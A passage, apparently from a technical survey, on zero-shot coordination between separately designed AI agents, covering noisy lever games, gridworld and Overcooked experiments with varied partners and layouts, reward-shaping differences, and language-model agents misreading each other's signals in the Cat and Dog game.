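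The larger problem also restores coordination in the example with errors of a thousandth. Suppose P(E) is equally likely to put the 0.9 payoff on any of the ten levers. Renaming the levers along with their readings then leaves the larger problem unchanged, so the symmetries return. Under other-play, pulling the lever with the highest reading earns 0.11 and pulling the one with the lowest reading earns 0.9. Other-play therefore chooses the lowest reading, and both agents again pull the tenth lever.

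Game theorists have used this construction since 1967. As Rubinstein recounts, John Harsanyi summarized each player's private information as a "type" and assumed that players know their own types and that the probabilities of all the types are common knowledge. In the noisy lever game, an agent's type is its copy. Garrido-Merchán notes that reinforcement learning uses the same device under a different name when a designer trains one agent on a family of tasks without telling it which task it faces. The common prior over types there is the program that generates the training tasks, so designers who want to share a prior could share a task generator.

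Garrido-Merchán also points out that, with more than one agent, players may want to hide their type, as a card player hides a good hand. Agents with a shared reward have no such motive, so each can treat the other's actions as honest evidence about the environment.

### Two levers and one pull

A small example shows how much private errors reduce the agents' payoff. Two levers have true payoffs of 6 and 4 when the agents pull the same one, and the agents lose 2 when they pull different ones. Each agent sees both levers' payoffs with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 2 and pulls the lever with the higher reading.

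The difference between an agent's two readings has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. The agent picks the better lever whenever this difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(2/2.83) ≈ 0.76. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Since the two agents' errors are independent, there are three outcomes:

- Both pull the better lever, with probability 0.76² ≈ 0.58, and earn 6.
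- Both pull the worse lever, with probability 0.24² ≈ 0.06, and earn 4.
- They pull different levers, with probability 2 · 0.76 · 0.24 ≈ 0.36, and lose 2.

The expected reward is about 2.97. Other arrangements compare as follows:

| What the agents know or do | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Both have noisy copies with separate errors | 2.97 |
| One has an exact copy, the other a noisy one | 4.08 |
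| Both always pull one lever, agreed in advance without knowing the payoffs | 5.00 |
| Both have the same noisy copy | 5.52 |
| Both have exact copies | 6.00 |

Two agents with the same wrong copy do better than a pair in which one agent knows the truth. Pulling the worse lever together yields 2 less than the best outcome, while a mismatch yields 8 less. For the same reason, the agents would do better to ignore their readings and always pull, say, the left lever. Following the readings is better only when the standard deviation of the errors is below about 0.94.

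But the designers cannot use this, because "pull the left lever" is a convention and they have no shared names for the levers. With a single pull and independent errors, they have to accept the 2.97.

### Training with a partner who has a different copy

In standard zero-shot coordination, training looks for the policy π₁ with the highest average return

J(π₁(E), π₂(E), E),

where the average covers the possible environments E and partner policies π₂. Both agents know E and act in E. In the noisy version, the return becomes

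J(π₁(E_A, N_A, N_B), π₂(E_B, N_A, N_B), E),

where N_A and N_B are the noise models. The average now also covers the two copies. Each agent acts on its own copy and on what it knows about both agents' errors, but the score comes from the true environment. An agent trained this way gets to practise with a partner whose copy disagrees with its own.

For the lever games, Anwar and colleagues used noisy other-play, which applies other-play to the larger Dec-POMDP. They drew every lever's payoff from the same distribution, so swapping any two levers' names doesn't change the problem, and three levers can be relabelled in 3! = 6 ways. Agents can therefore rely on their readings of the payoffs but not on a lever's number.

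For their gridworld experiments, they adapted a method that trains an agent with a varied population of partners. The program first trains eight agents by self-play and encourages variety by changing the reward to

R(s, a) − α log p̄(a | s),

where p̄(a | s) is the population's average probability of taking action a in state s. Rare actions thus earn a bonus. A new agent then learns to work with the whole population and practises most with the partners it finds hardest. Anwar and colleagues began this stage without noise and raised the noise gradually. When they skipped the gradual increase, the agents failed to learn to coordinate well.

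Either method can use one fixed noise model or many. To train over many, the program first draws a noise level for each agent, then uses it to generate that agent's copy. The two draws together define a single distribution over copies, so the reduction to the standard problem still holds. In the lever games, the noise levels are standard deviations drawn uniformly between 0 and 5, and each agent sees both levels and its own readings.

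### Results with one pull

The experiments used three levers. Each payoff comes from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and a mismatch costs 2. The typical size of the errors in a copy depends on the agent's noise level. In Anwar and colleagues' illustration, the copies look like this:

| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Agent A's copy | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
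| Agent B's copy | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

A pulls lever 2 and B pulls lever 3, so they lose 2.

The results can be compared with four baselines. If both agents saw exact copies of the payoffs, they would always pull the best of the three levers and earn 6.69 on average. If both have a noise level of 2 and each pulls the lever with its own highest reading, they match 53% of the time and earn about 2.7. A pair that always pulls the same agreed lever averages 5. If each agent instead chooses its fixed lever independently, they match one time in three and average 0.33.

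Self-play agents did well with their training partners and generally badly with others, and the reference values suggest why. At a noise level of 2, for example, a training pair earns nearly twice as much by always pulling one particular lever as by following its readings, but separate runs can settle on different levers.

Noisy other-play rules out agreeing on a fixed lever. Agents trained with it at a fixed noise level coordinated better than self-play agents, and they did best with partners that had the same noise level.

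Training over many noise levels made almost no difference in the game with one pull, as one would expect, because the best action does not depend on the noise levels. As long as the readings contain any information, the lever with the highest reading is the most likely to be the best and to attract the partner. Even if an agent knows that its partner's copy is exact, it cannot follow the partner's choice, because it has to act before seeing it.

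### Results with sixteen pulls

In the longer version, the payoffs stay the same for 16 rounds. Each agent sees its copy of them at the start. After each round, it also sees which lever the other pulled, so the worse-informed agent can learn from the better-informed one.

If the payoffs and the errors in the table's copies both have a standard deviation of 2, the best estimate of a payoff is halfway between the agent's reading and the overall mean of 5. A therefore estimates 6.0 for lever 2 and 4.7 for the next best. B estimates 5.3 for lever 3 and 5.0 for lever 2. B's preference is so slight that seeing A pull lever 2 should reverse it, whereas A's is strong enough that A should still prefer lever 2 after seeing B pull lever 3. If B switches and A stays, the pair loses 2 once and then earns 6 fifteen times, for a total of 88. If each keeps following its own copy, they lose 32 in total.

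Exactly one agent has to switch levers for their choices to match. If both stay, or if both switch to the other's lever, they miss again. Neither agent can see how strong the other's preference is. When the copies are about equally reliable, the agents may need several rounds to settle on the same lever.

A large difference in noise levels makes the roles much clearer. Suppose A's copy is exact and B's errors have a standard deviation of 5. B should then give its own reading a weight of 4/(4 + 25), or 14%, so it would estimate a payoff of about 5.7 from a reading of 10. B learns far more from A's first pull than from its own copy. Because both agents know the noise levels, A can keep pulling the best lever while B copies A from the second round on. Even if they always missed in the first round, they would average 98.4 over the 16 rounds, compared with 107.1 for a pair with exact copies.

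Anwar and colleagues found this pattern in agents trained over many noise levels. A pair with noise levels of 0 and 5 performed about as well as a pair with two exact copies. In every pairing they tried, agents trained this way were almost always pulling the same lever by the final round.

When agents trained at one fixed noise level were paired with partners at a different level, they did only as well as if both had had the noisier copy. Some pairs with levels of 0 and 5 were still pulling different levers in the last round. Their training probably explains this. Two agents with exact copies never disagree about the best lever, so an agent trained in such a pair gets hardly any practice at sticking with its lever after a mismatch. An agent trained with an equally ill-informed partner learns that the partner's pulls are weak evidence.

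*Noisy ZSC*, an earlier workshop version, also reported that ignoring the noise does the most harm in repeated games. Its experiments indicated that agents need their copies, their knowledge of each other's noise models and their experience in the true environment to do well.

These results come from a small number of agents. The main comparison used three noise models per game and two agents for each, and an appendix added a third agent and more noise models.

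Repetition can also help agents that nobody has trained to coordinate. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied language models in games that repeat forever. Each agent sees every action but only its own noisy payoffs. It randomly draws a guess about its payoffs and the others' strategies, favoring more plausible guesses, and plays well against it. Kang proved that play eventually comes close to an equilibrium if the agents' initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens.

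This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a lever game, because "eventually" could mean long after round 16, and pulling the worst lever together forever is also an equilibrium if it has a higher payoff than a mismatch. Kang's agents keep receiving evidence about the payoffs, while the lever agents see only their initial readings and each other's pulls. Kang also uses "zero-shot" differently, to mean that the models get no extra training for the games. The experiments paired copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, so they did not test separately developed agents together.

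### When the shared assumptions are wrong

Anwar and colleagues then tested what happens when the remaining shared knowledge is inaccurate, mainly in the 16-round game.

In one test, each agent knew its own noise level but saw its partner's noise level with some error added. The error had a standard deviation of 0.5 in one version and 2 in the other. The second is large, since noise levels range only from 0 to 5. Agents trained over many noise levels still coordinated well.

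The game's structure explains some of this robustness. The noise levels matter mainly for deciding who should follow whom, and a rough estimate is usually enough for that. If A's level is 0 and B's is 5, an error with a standard deviation of 2 leads A to mistake B for the better-informed agent less than 1% of the time. When the two levels are close, agents will often misjudge which is lower, but then neither copy is much better than the other.

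Designers may not know P(E), the distribution of tasks, so Anwar and colleagues also trained agents on a flat prior, in which all payoffs within a range are equally likely, and tested them on the true bell-shaped distribution. These agents pulled the same lever as their partners about as often as agents trained on the true distribution did. Anwar and colleagues caution that the result may depend on how closely the flat prior resembles the true distribution.

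They also paired an agent trained over many noise levels with one trained at a fixed level. The pair did little better than two agents trained at fixed levels, because a better-informed agent can lead only if its partner follows, and the partner can follow only if the leader holds its position. A designer therefore gains little by adopting the method if the other designer doesn't. As with any other learning rule in zero-shot coordination, the designers have to agree on it in advance.

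The last test increased the number of agents, up to five in the 16-round game. Coordination worsened as the group grew, even without noise, and the decline tended to be steeper with noise. In a single round of the two-lever example, two agents that each pick the better lever with probability 0.76 agree 64% of the time, but five such agents all agree only 25% of the time.

### Common knowledge one level up

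One objection to noisy zero-shot coordination is that it still relies on common knowledge. Designers no longer have to share an exact environment, but they do have to share a probability distribution over environments and a noise model for each agent. These may be harder to agree on. Two robot makers could exchange a simulator file, but each might not know how large its own errors are, let alone the other's.

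Economists have had the same worry about their own models. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from Robert Wilson's 1987 complaint that game theory relied on too much common knowledge, such as "one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences or information". A publicly known noise model is an assumption of this type.

Wilson still expected progress to come from repeatedly weakening such assumptions, and noisy zero-shot coordination is one such step. Harsanyi's construction shows how to take the next one. As Bergemann and Morris put it, less common knowledge corresponds to a larger set of types. In the test with uncertain noise levels, for example, an agent's type consists of its readings, its own noise level and its rough estimate of the partner's level. Only the distribution of errors in that estimate still has to be common knowledge.

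In theory, designers could model beliefs about beliefs without limit. Rubinstein cites a result by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir that, under quite general conditions, some set of types is large enough to represent any situation without common knowledge. Garrido-Merchán notes that no finite model can contain the whole sequence of beliefs. In practice, designers have to stop at some level, and it is useful to ask how much harm an error at that level would do.

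In the lever games, errors about the payoffs clearly do more harm than errors one level up, about the noise or the distribution of payoffs. Errors of a thousandth in the payoffs are enough to lower ordinary other-play from 0.9 to 0.11. But agents trained over many noise levels tolerate large errors about their partner's noise, and a wrong distribution of payoffs hardly affects how often agents match.

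But both tests leave the levers interchangeable. The flat prior treats all three levers alike, as the true distribution does, so the lever with the highest reading remains the natural choice. The test also compared agents trained on the true prior with agents trained on the flat one, but did not pair designers who held different priors.

Agents whose priors favour different levers can fail to coordinate most of the time. Suppose designer A believes that lever 1 pays 6 on average and lever 2 pays 4, while designer B believes the opposite. Payoffs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2, and the agents' readings have errors with a standard deviation of 5. A's agent will pull lever 1 unless its reading for lever 2 is higher by more than 12.5, and B's agent will pull lever 2 unless its reading for lever 1 is higher by the same margin. If A is right about the averages, the agents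 pull different levers about nine times in ten in a single round. If they shared A's prior, they would match about 94% of the time. This is the door and window example again, except that the designers disagree about average payoffs instead of exact ones.

More rounds may not settle such a disagreement either. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior cannot have different estimates of a probability if those estimates are common knowledge. The theorem does not apply without a common prior. Both agents can see every pull and still interpret it differently, each attributing the other's choice to a bad reading.

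Whether a smaller difference in priors matters depends on how close the agents' priors are to the point where the best action changes. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which a company decides whether to fight a new competitor that may be strong or weak. If both types of competitor enter the market, the company should fight only if it thinks the chance of a strong one is below one third. Two advisers who put that chance at 40% and 90% would both advise against fighting, while two who put it at 30% and 40% would disagree.

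Research on auctions gives another reason not to generalise from the lever games. In a standard model where bidders know only their own valuation of an item, sealed-bid auctions bring the seller the same average revenue whether the winner pays their own bid or the second-highest one. Bergemann and Morris report that this result fails once each bidder also has a noisy signal of the other's valuation. Changing only what the bidders know about each other leaves the seller unable to tell, in general, which format will earn more.

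## Partners of unknown speed and sight, and kitchens never seen before

In the lever games, every agent can pull every lever, and only the payoffs are uncertain. Robots from different makers also differ in what they can do. A slow robot cannot follow a plan made for two fast ones, and a robot with a narrow camera misses a signal from across the room. To test agents that do not know how capable their partner is, Anwar and colleagues built two gridworlds, in which agents move from square to square. The larger Dec-POMDP from the lever games also covers these cases, because a partner's speed is part of the transition probabilities and its sight is part of the observation probabilities.

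### Four mines and a key

The first world is a grid of 8 by 8 squares, and an episode lasts 32 steps. Two agents start together in a corner and earn a reward when both stand on the same mine. One mine always has the same location and a reward of 1. Three others are placed at random, with rewards that average 10, 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 2. An agent sees only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it, so the pair has to walk near these richer mines to find them.

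The agents observe payoffs with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. These errors matter little here, because a mine worth about 10 almost never looks worse than one worth 1. Time limits the agents more. A key lies in the corner farthest from the start, and if both agents stand on it together, all their later rewards triple. The agents can move only up, down and sideways, so the key is 14 moves away.

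| Speed | Acts | Actions per episode | After the walk to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Every step | 32 | 18 actions left |
| Medium | Every 2 steps | 16 | 2 actions left |
| Low | Every 4 steps | 8 | Cannot reach it |

Each agent knows its own speed but not its partner's. Both have to be on the square, so the slower agent limits what the pair can do. Two fast agents can fetch the key and still search for a rich mine, but a fast agent with a slow partner would wait at the key for nothing. Slow agents usually do best by going straight to the sure mine. That takes seven of their eight actions, so a single step off the path makes them miss it.

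A fast agent could work out its partner's speed by watching, because a slow partner stands still for at least three steps out of four. But the agent can see only a block of nine squares, so if it runs ahead to explore, it loses sight of the partner it needs.

### Two agents and a barrier

In the second world, a barrier separates two areas of three rows by six columns, with one agent in each. Every square has a reward, and the two areas mirror each other. The pair earns a square's reward if the agents stand on matching squares and each correctly names the other's secret token, which takes one of nine values and changes at every step. Otherwise they lose 1.

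An agent can read its partner's token only if the partner is in view. Agents always face the barrier and see between 2 and 12 columns ahead. The rewards rise with distance from the barrier, and so does how far both agents need to see. In the last row, an agent's view includes its own column.

| Column, counted from the barrier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
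| View that both agents need | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Two agents that see 12 columns should therefore meet in column 6. If one of them sees only four columns, they should meet in column 2, where they earn an average of 8 per step. In column 6 the near-sighted agent would have to guess the token and would be right one time in nine, for an average of 24/9 − 8/9, or about 1.8.

Each agent knows its own view and gets a noisy reading of its partner's, which is exact half the time, off by one column 30% of the time and off by two columns 20% of the time. In most cases, a far-sighted agent relying on this reading alone would pick the right column only 65% of the time. It can do better by watching where its near-sighted partner stops, since the partner knows its own limit exactly. Unlike in the repeated lever game, where the better-informed agent should lead, the agent that sees less should lead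 here, provided both realise which of them that is.

### Training with a population of partners

For both gridworlds, Anwar and colleagues used population-based training, which trains an agent with a varied pool of partners. The agent does not know which partner it has, so it must learn to adjust to that partner's actions.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to make the pool of partners varied. The simplest is to train the partners from different random seeds. Fictitious Co-Play also saves copies of each partner from the start, middle and end of its training, so that the pool includes clumsy partners as well as skilled ones. Other methods give partners a bonus for actions that are rare in the pool, as Anwar and colleagues did, or give each partner its own random extra rewards.

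Anwar and colleagues trained their agents in three rounds:

1. They trained eight self-play agents for each world.
2. They trained new agents with these eight. The rewards looked different to each agent, but learner and partner always had the same speed or the same view.
3. They added the successful agents from the second round to the pool, which then had 9 to 18 members, and trained a last group with partners of varying speed or view.

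The agents probably needed the gradual increase in noise because they had to learn to find mines and read tokens before they could learn to allow for errors. The gridworlds also required more training, with 300 million steps for the mines and 500 million for the barrier, compared with 20 million for each lever game.

### Like partners and unlike ones

Self-play agents did well with copies of themselves but mostly badly with others, as in the lever games. Agents from the second round coordinated well with partners that had the same speed or view. With partners that differed in speed or view, they did only about as well as if both agents had the weaker one's handicap.

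Practice with varied partners largely repaired this. It also had an unintended effect in the mine world. Slow agents from the third round earned more with other slow agents than those that had trained only with slow partners, even though that training was for exactly this pairing. Anwar and colleagues explain that slow agents on their own rarely come across a rich mine, and so never learn that such mines are worth using. Fast partners led them to some during training. Afterwards they used a rich mine when they happened to see one and otherwise walked to the sure mine.

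That makes the gain in the mine world harder to interpret. Some of it comes from better knowledge of the world, which would help any agent, and the rest from coping with a partner of unknown speed. Nobody has separated the two. One way would be to train slow agents with slow partners but start some episodes next to a rich mine.

Even agents in the third group did not always end an episode on the same square in the mine world, whereas such agents almost always finished on the same lever in the repeated lever game. This is unsurprising, since a lever agent sees every pull its partner makes, but an agent in the mine world can lose sight of its partner for most of the episode. As in the lever game, training only one of the two agents this way helped little, apart from small gains in some pairings, such as a slow agent with a medium one.

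A bigger pool of training partners would not necessarily help. Ni and colleagues argue that an agent trained against a pool can settle on one fixed strategy that works passably with every partner, because this is much easier to learn than telling partners apart. They show this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, scoring +1 if right and −1 if wrong, or passes for 0. He then learns the answer.

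Each Alice has her own code, one of the 4! = 24 ways to match four signals to four numbers. If all the codes are equally common, a Bob who never learns from earlier rounds can do no better than pass every time and score 0. A Bob who remembers the answers gains nothing on average from the first three new signals, but he can then work out the fourth and is right in all other rounds, for a total of about 13. In Ni and colleagues' tests, an agent trained on a small pool of Alices was competitive, but as the pool grew it resorted to a fixed policy. Ni and colleagues got better results by sorting the partners into groups that play well together, training one specialist for each group, and choosing a specialist during play by inferring what the partner intends to do. The same approach beat a single agent in Overcooked, by a margin that grew with the pool.

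The agents in both gridworlds still share a lot of knowledge. They all know that there are three speeds and how often readings of a partner's view are wrong. An agent from the third round is unsure which kind of partner it has, but its training included every kind it can meet.

### One pair and very many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, took nearly the opposite approach, training each agent only with a copy of itself but in a different layout every time. If S(π, ρ, m) is the score of policies π and ρ in layout m, population-based training maximises the average of S(π, ρ, m) over many partners ρ in one layout, whereas cross-environment cooperation maximises the average of S(π, π, m) over many layouts.

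Self-play produces arbitrary conventions that strangers may not share. Jha and colleagues' first test illustrates how varying the environment could help. Two agents, one red and one blue, start on opposite sides of a small grid and have to step onto different green squares, one above them and one below. A pair trained by ordinary self-play learns something like "red goes up, blue goes down", and another pair may learn the reverse. If the green squares and the starting positions change in every episode, "red goes up" no longer works, and an agent has to look at where its partner is heading.

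Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with separately trained partners in the original grid, where a perfect pair would score 0.955. Jha and colleagues had kept that grid out of the agents' training. In 100 other new grids, some of which are easier, the agents scored 0.966. Their advantage shrank when the task became harder. With a view of only 3 by 3 squares, they scored 0.74, compared with 0.61 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.03 for self-play. With a second pair of target squares, which made four good solutions instead of two, they scored 0.404 in the original grid, compared with 0.251 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.083 for self-play.

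The main experiment used Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in a pot, fetch a plate and deliver the soup, and both receive the reward for each delivery. Earlier work had mostly used the same five kitchens. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of these kitchens and places onions, plates, pots and delivery points at random. It ensures that the cooks can reach one of each, sometimes turns the kitchen by 90 degrees, and can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They excluded the original five from training and used them as a test.

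They compared these agents with three kinds that had trained in the test kitchen: self-play agents, Fictitious Co-Play agents, and agents trained with E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the learner also learns to predict its partner's actions. All trained for 3 billion steps, with six seeds each. Averaged over the five kitchens, the cross-environment agents had the highest cross-play scores, although they alone had never seen the kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored 0 because they had learned to go to a particular square and press a button, and the pot was no longer there.

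Extra training in one of the five kitchens improved an agent's cross-play there but lowered its score in new kitchens.

### The same kitchens, tested again

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* contains a later test by a different team, with ten seeds per method. The state-blocking study reports these cross-play scores:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment cooperation |
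|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 |

Training in many kitchens again beat plain self-play in all four kitchens, but it beat Fictitious Co-Play in only one. The Fictitious Co-Play agents had just 30 million steps of training, a hundredth of what Jha and colleagues gave theirs, so the two teams' versions of the method evidently differ. These agents had also practised in the kitchen where they were tested. Jha and colleagues' firm finding is that varied layouts make self-play agents much better with strangers and let them work in new kitchens. It is still unclear whether varied layouts help more than varied partners when the designer knows the kitchen.

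Counter Circuit, the worst case in the table, has a long counter in the middle. Cooks can pass onions over it or carry them around it in either direction, so many conventions are possible. This is consistent with the drop in the small grid when the number of solutions rose from two to four.

### Varying the partners as well

Jha and colleagues tried varying both partners and kitchens during training by adding E3T to their method, with a partner that acted at random half the time. The average score in the five original kitchens dropped from 130.51 to 28.21. They attributed the drop to the extra noise in training and expected that larger networks and more practice would be needed.

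Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination work. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains six partners by self-play across generated kitchens and saves an early, a middle and a late copy of each. A new agent then trains with these partners, again in a different kitchen each time. The partners are varied but not random, so the agent can learn from their behaviour.

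As a second task, the new agent predicts the next state of the kitchen from what it has seen and its own action. The next state also depends on the partner's action, so the agent can't predict it well without some model of its partner. Cross-play scores fell clearly when Zhang and colleagues removed this task.

They first tested the method in a grid where both agents must go to the same one of two goals. With new goal positions and new partners, agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as agents trained by the new method. Jha and colleagues' agents did well in the same positions with familiar partners, so their lower scores came from conventions that had survived training on varied layouts. Similar conventions appeared in the kitchens. In Coordination Ring, some self-play partners set off clockwise with an onion and others anticlockwise, though all had trained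 in a huge variety of kitchens. Going clockwise makes sense in any kitchen with a block in the middle, so moving the pots around does not remove the convention.

In Overcooked, Cross-Environment Co-Play had not trained in the five original kitchens but had the highest average cross-play score in them, and it beat the older method in 100 new ones. Its partners were no more varied than usual, scoring 0.299 on Zhang and colleagues' measure of how differently the members of a pool act in the same situation, against 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.429 for the most varied pool in the comparison.

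The agents also adjusted to their partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two of the three onions a soup needs, and the nearer pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to drop its onion in the nearer pot and leave the rest to the partner, but with a poorly trained one, it tends to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself.

### Human cooks

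Both teams also tested their agents with people, in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Jha and colleagues' study had 80 participants, 40 in each kitchen. With these participants, the cross-environment agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in the kitchen used for the test. Yet participants rated the cross-environment agents the most adaptable, the most enjoyable and the least frustrating, and these agents bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way to its partner will also go along with the partner's bad plans, which lowers the score.

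In Zhang and colleagues' study, 73 people each played one round with six kinds of agent. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest scores, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, including Jha and colleagues' agents. E3T, which had previously scored best with people, was not among the six, so the two studies do not show how the new method compares with it.

### A new kitchen is still a shared one

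In all of these Overcooked tests, both cooks share a kitchen and see all of it correctly from the first step. The rules and rewards are the same in every kitchen. A layout may be new to both agents, but neither has a wrong idea of it or reason to think the other does. The results therefore show generalisation to new layouts and partners, but not that agents can coordinate when their models conflict, for instance when one cook's map puts the pot on the left wall and the other's puts it on the right.

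Anwar and colleagues do test conflicting models in their gridworlds, where each agent has its own readings of the rewards and may misjudge its partner's abilities. But these gridworlds are much smaller, and the range of partners is narrow.

Training in many kitchens may still help an agent handle such conflicts, because an agent that has learned to watch its partner relies less on its own map. Nobody has tested this in Overcooked, and nobody has paired agents trained on kitchens from two different generators, although separate designers would probably write different generators. For example, one generator might never produce a kitchen in which the cooks have to pass things over a counter.

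### Partners trained on different rewards

One kind of disagreement between designers has reached Overcooked. Deliveries are too rare for an agent to learn from at first, so designers usually add small rewards for useful steps such as picking up a dish. This is called reward shaping, and each designer chooses the amounts. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, from April 2026, compares it to car makers who all want to reach the destination but weigh speed and safety differently. The training reward is

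R = (reward for deliveries) + w₁f₁ + … + w₆f₆,

where each f is a feature such as putting an ingredient in a pot or being near the soup, and each weight w lies between 0 and 10.

The proposed remedy is to choose ten sets of weights, train a population and a best response to it for each set, and let the ten resulting agents vote on every action. The test partners were trained with random weights and a different algorithm. The table gives the rewards for deliveries in three kitchens. "Grid" spreads the weights evenly over their range, and "network" picks weights that a small neural network predicts will work well.

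| Kitchen | One agent | Ten agents, same weights | Ten agents, grid | Ten agents, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 131.4 | 123.2 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 69.7 | 78.5 |

Voting alone raised scores a good deal, and more than tripled the score in Random3. Varying the weights then raised scores by 62% to 119% over ten agents with the same weights.

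The state-blocking study also gives partners different rewards, but does so to train an agent. It penalises a partner for coming near chosen states, so the partner has to do the job another way, such as by walking round the other side of the counter. The agent earns the normal reward and practises with both these partners and copies of itself. In Counter Circuit, its cross-play score was 168, compared with 38 when it trained without the penalised partners. In tests with 40 human participants, it also scored highest in all five kitchens.

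Neither result shows how much the disagreement itself lowers scores. That would require pairing the same agents with partners whose weights match theirs and with partners whose weights differ, while keeping everything else the same. The April study used partners with matching weights in short checks during training, but those checks scored the ten agents separately, before they voted. Its final scores all come from pairings with partners that differ in both weights and algorithm, so a low score could be due to either difference or to a different random seed.

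## Language models that read the same game differently

An agent built on a language model needs no simulator. Its designer describes the task in words, and the model picks its moves from that description, usually without any training on the task. Two such agents can be given the same rules and payoffs and still play as if they were in different games, because one description lists the options in a different order, calls a signal "red" instead of "on", or is written in German. These differences are only a matter of naming in a Dec-POMDP, but a language model uses them as clues about what to do.

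Hayler and colleagues studied this with small games. They went into most detail on Cat and Dog, which Hu and colleagues had devised to test off-belief learning.

### The price of showing Bob the animal

Alice sees the pet and can signal with a light, on or off, before Bob guesses. As a reminder, the shared rewards are:

| Alice | Bob | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Does not play | 1 |
| Pays 5 to remove the barrier | Names the animal he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |
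| Uses the light | Reads it as she meant it | 10 |
| Uses the light | Reads it the opposite way | −10 |
| Uses the light | Stops | 0.5 |

Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light the way Alice meant it. If he guesses, signalling earns

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

on average, which beats the sure 5 only if q is above 3/4. For strangers, "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so q is ½ and the light earns 0 on average. A stranger should therefore pay the 5.

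Alice cannot rely on Bob to stop when he is unsure, because guessing earns him more than stopping once he thinks one reading is more than 52.5% likely. Removing the barrier works with any Bob who names the animal in front of him.

### Text agents and code agents

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the description of the game, its own role and what has happened so far, and replies with one move. A code agent reads only the description and writes a Python program for both players. One model's program for Alice can then be paired with another model's program for Bob. Neither kind practises, so each program takes the place of a training run. The agents can communicate only through their moves in the game.

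The prompts explained how cross-play works and asked for policies that do well in it. Code agents also got a warning that incompatible conventions are a common cause of poor coordination.

To limit costs, the team ran only two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, as text agents in all nine games, each playing with itself. The table shows how often they failed badly, which in Cat and Dog means a wrong guess.

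| Game | What the agents have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal the animal or show it | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-hoc conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game, with levers in place of animals | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-hoc conventions, permuted | Do the same with buttons that trigger unknown signals | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card through a move; one code is best | 23% | 10% |
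| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Do the same when two codes are equally good | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Matrix Game | Pick a row and a column that meet in a high-paying cell | 34% | 22% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends in a tunnel with a one-agent bottleneck | 0% | 2% |
| Permuted Levers | Match on one of five levers that each agent sees under different numbers | 2% | 2% |

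Hayler and colleagues consider the failure rates in the first seven games high, a strict standard they apply because they think agents should almost never fail in games this simple. Grok 4.1 Fast's 4% in the second game is two failures in 50 episodes, only one more than an acceptable 2%. But most of the other rates are at least 10%, even though both players were the same model and shared all its tendencies.

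The other models in the main tests were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B, Ministral-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think. Follow-up tests added GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had newer models than these. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *GT-HarmBench*, a set of test games for language models, that the providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro have withdrawn them.

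### Opposite signals, each "natural"

When different models played Alice and Bob, scores in Cat and Dog fell well below 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini reasoned that neither code was inherently better and that removing the barrier was "very safe". It then decided that a lit light usually means the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as an active warning, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, and never considered stopping.

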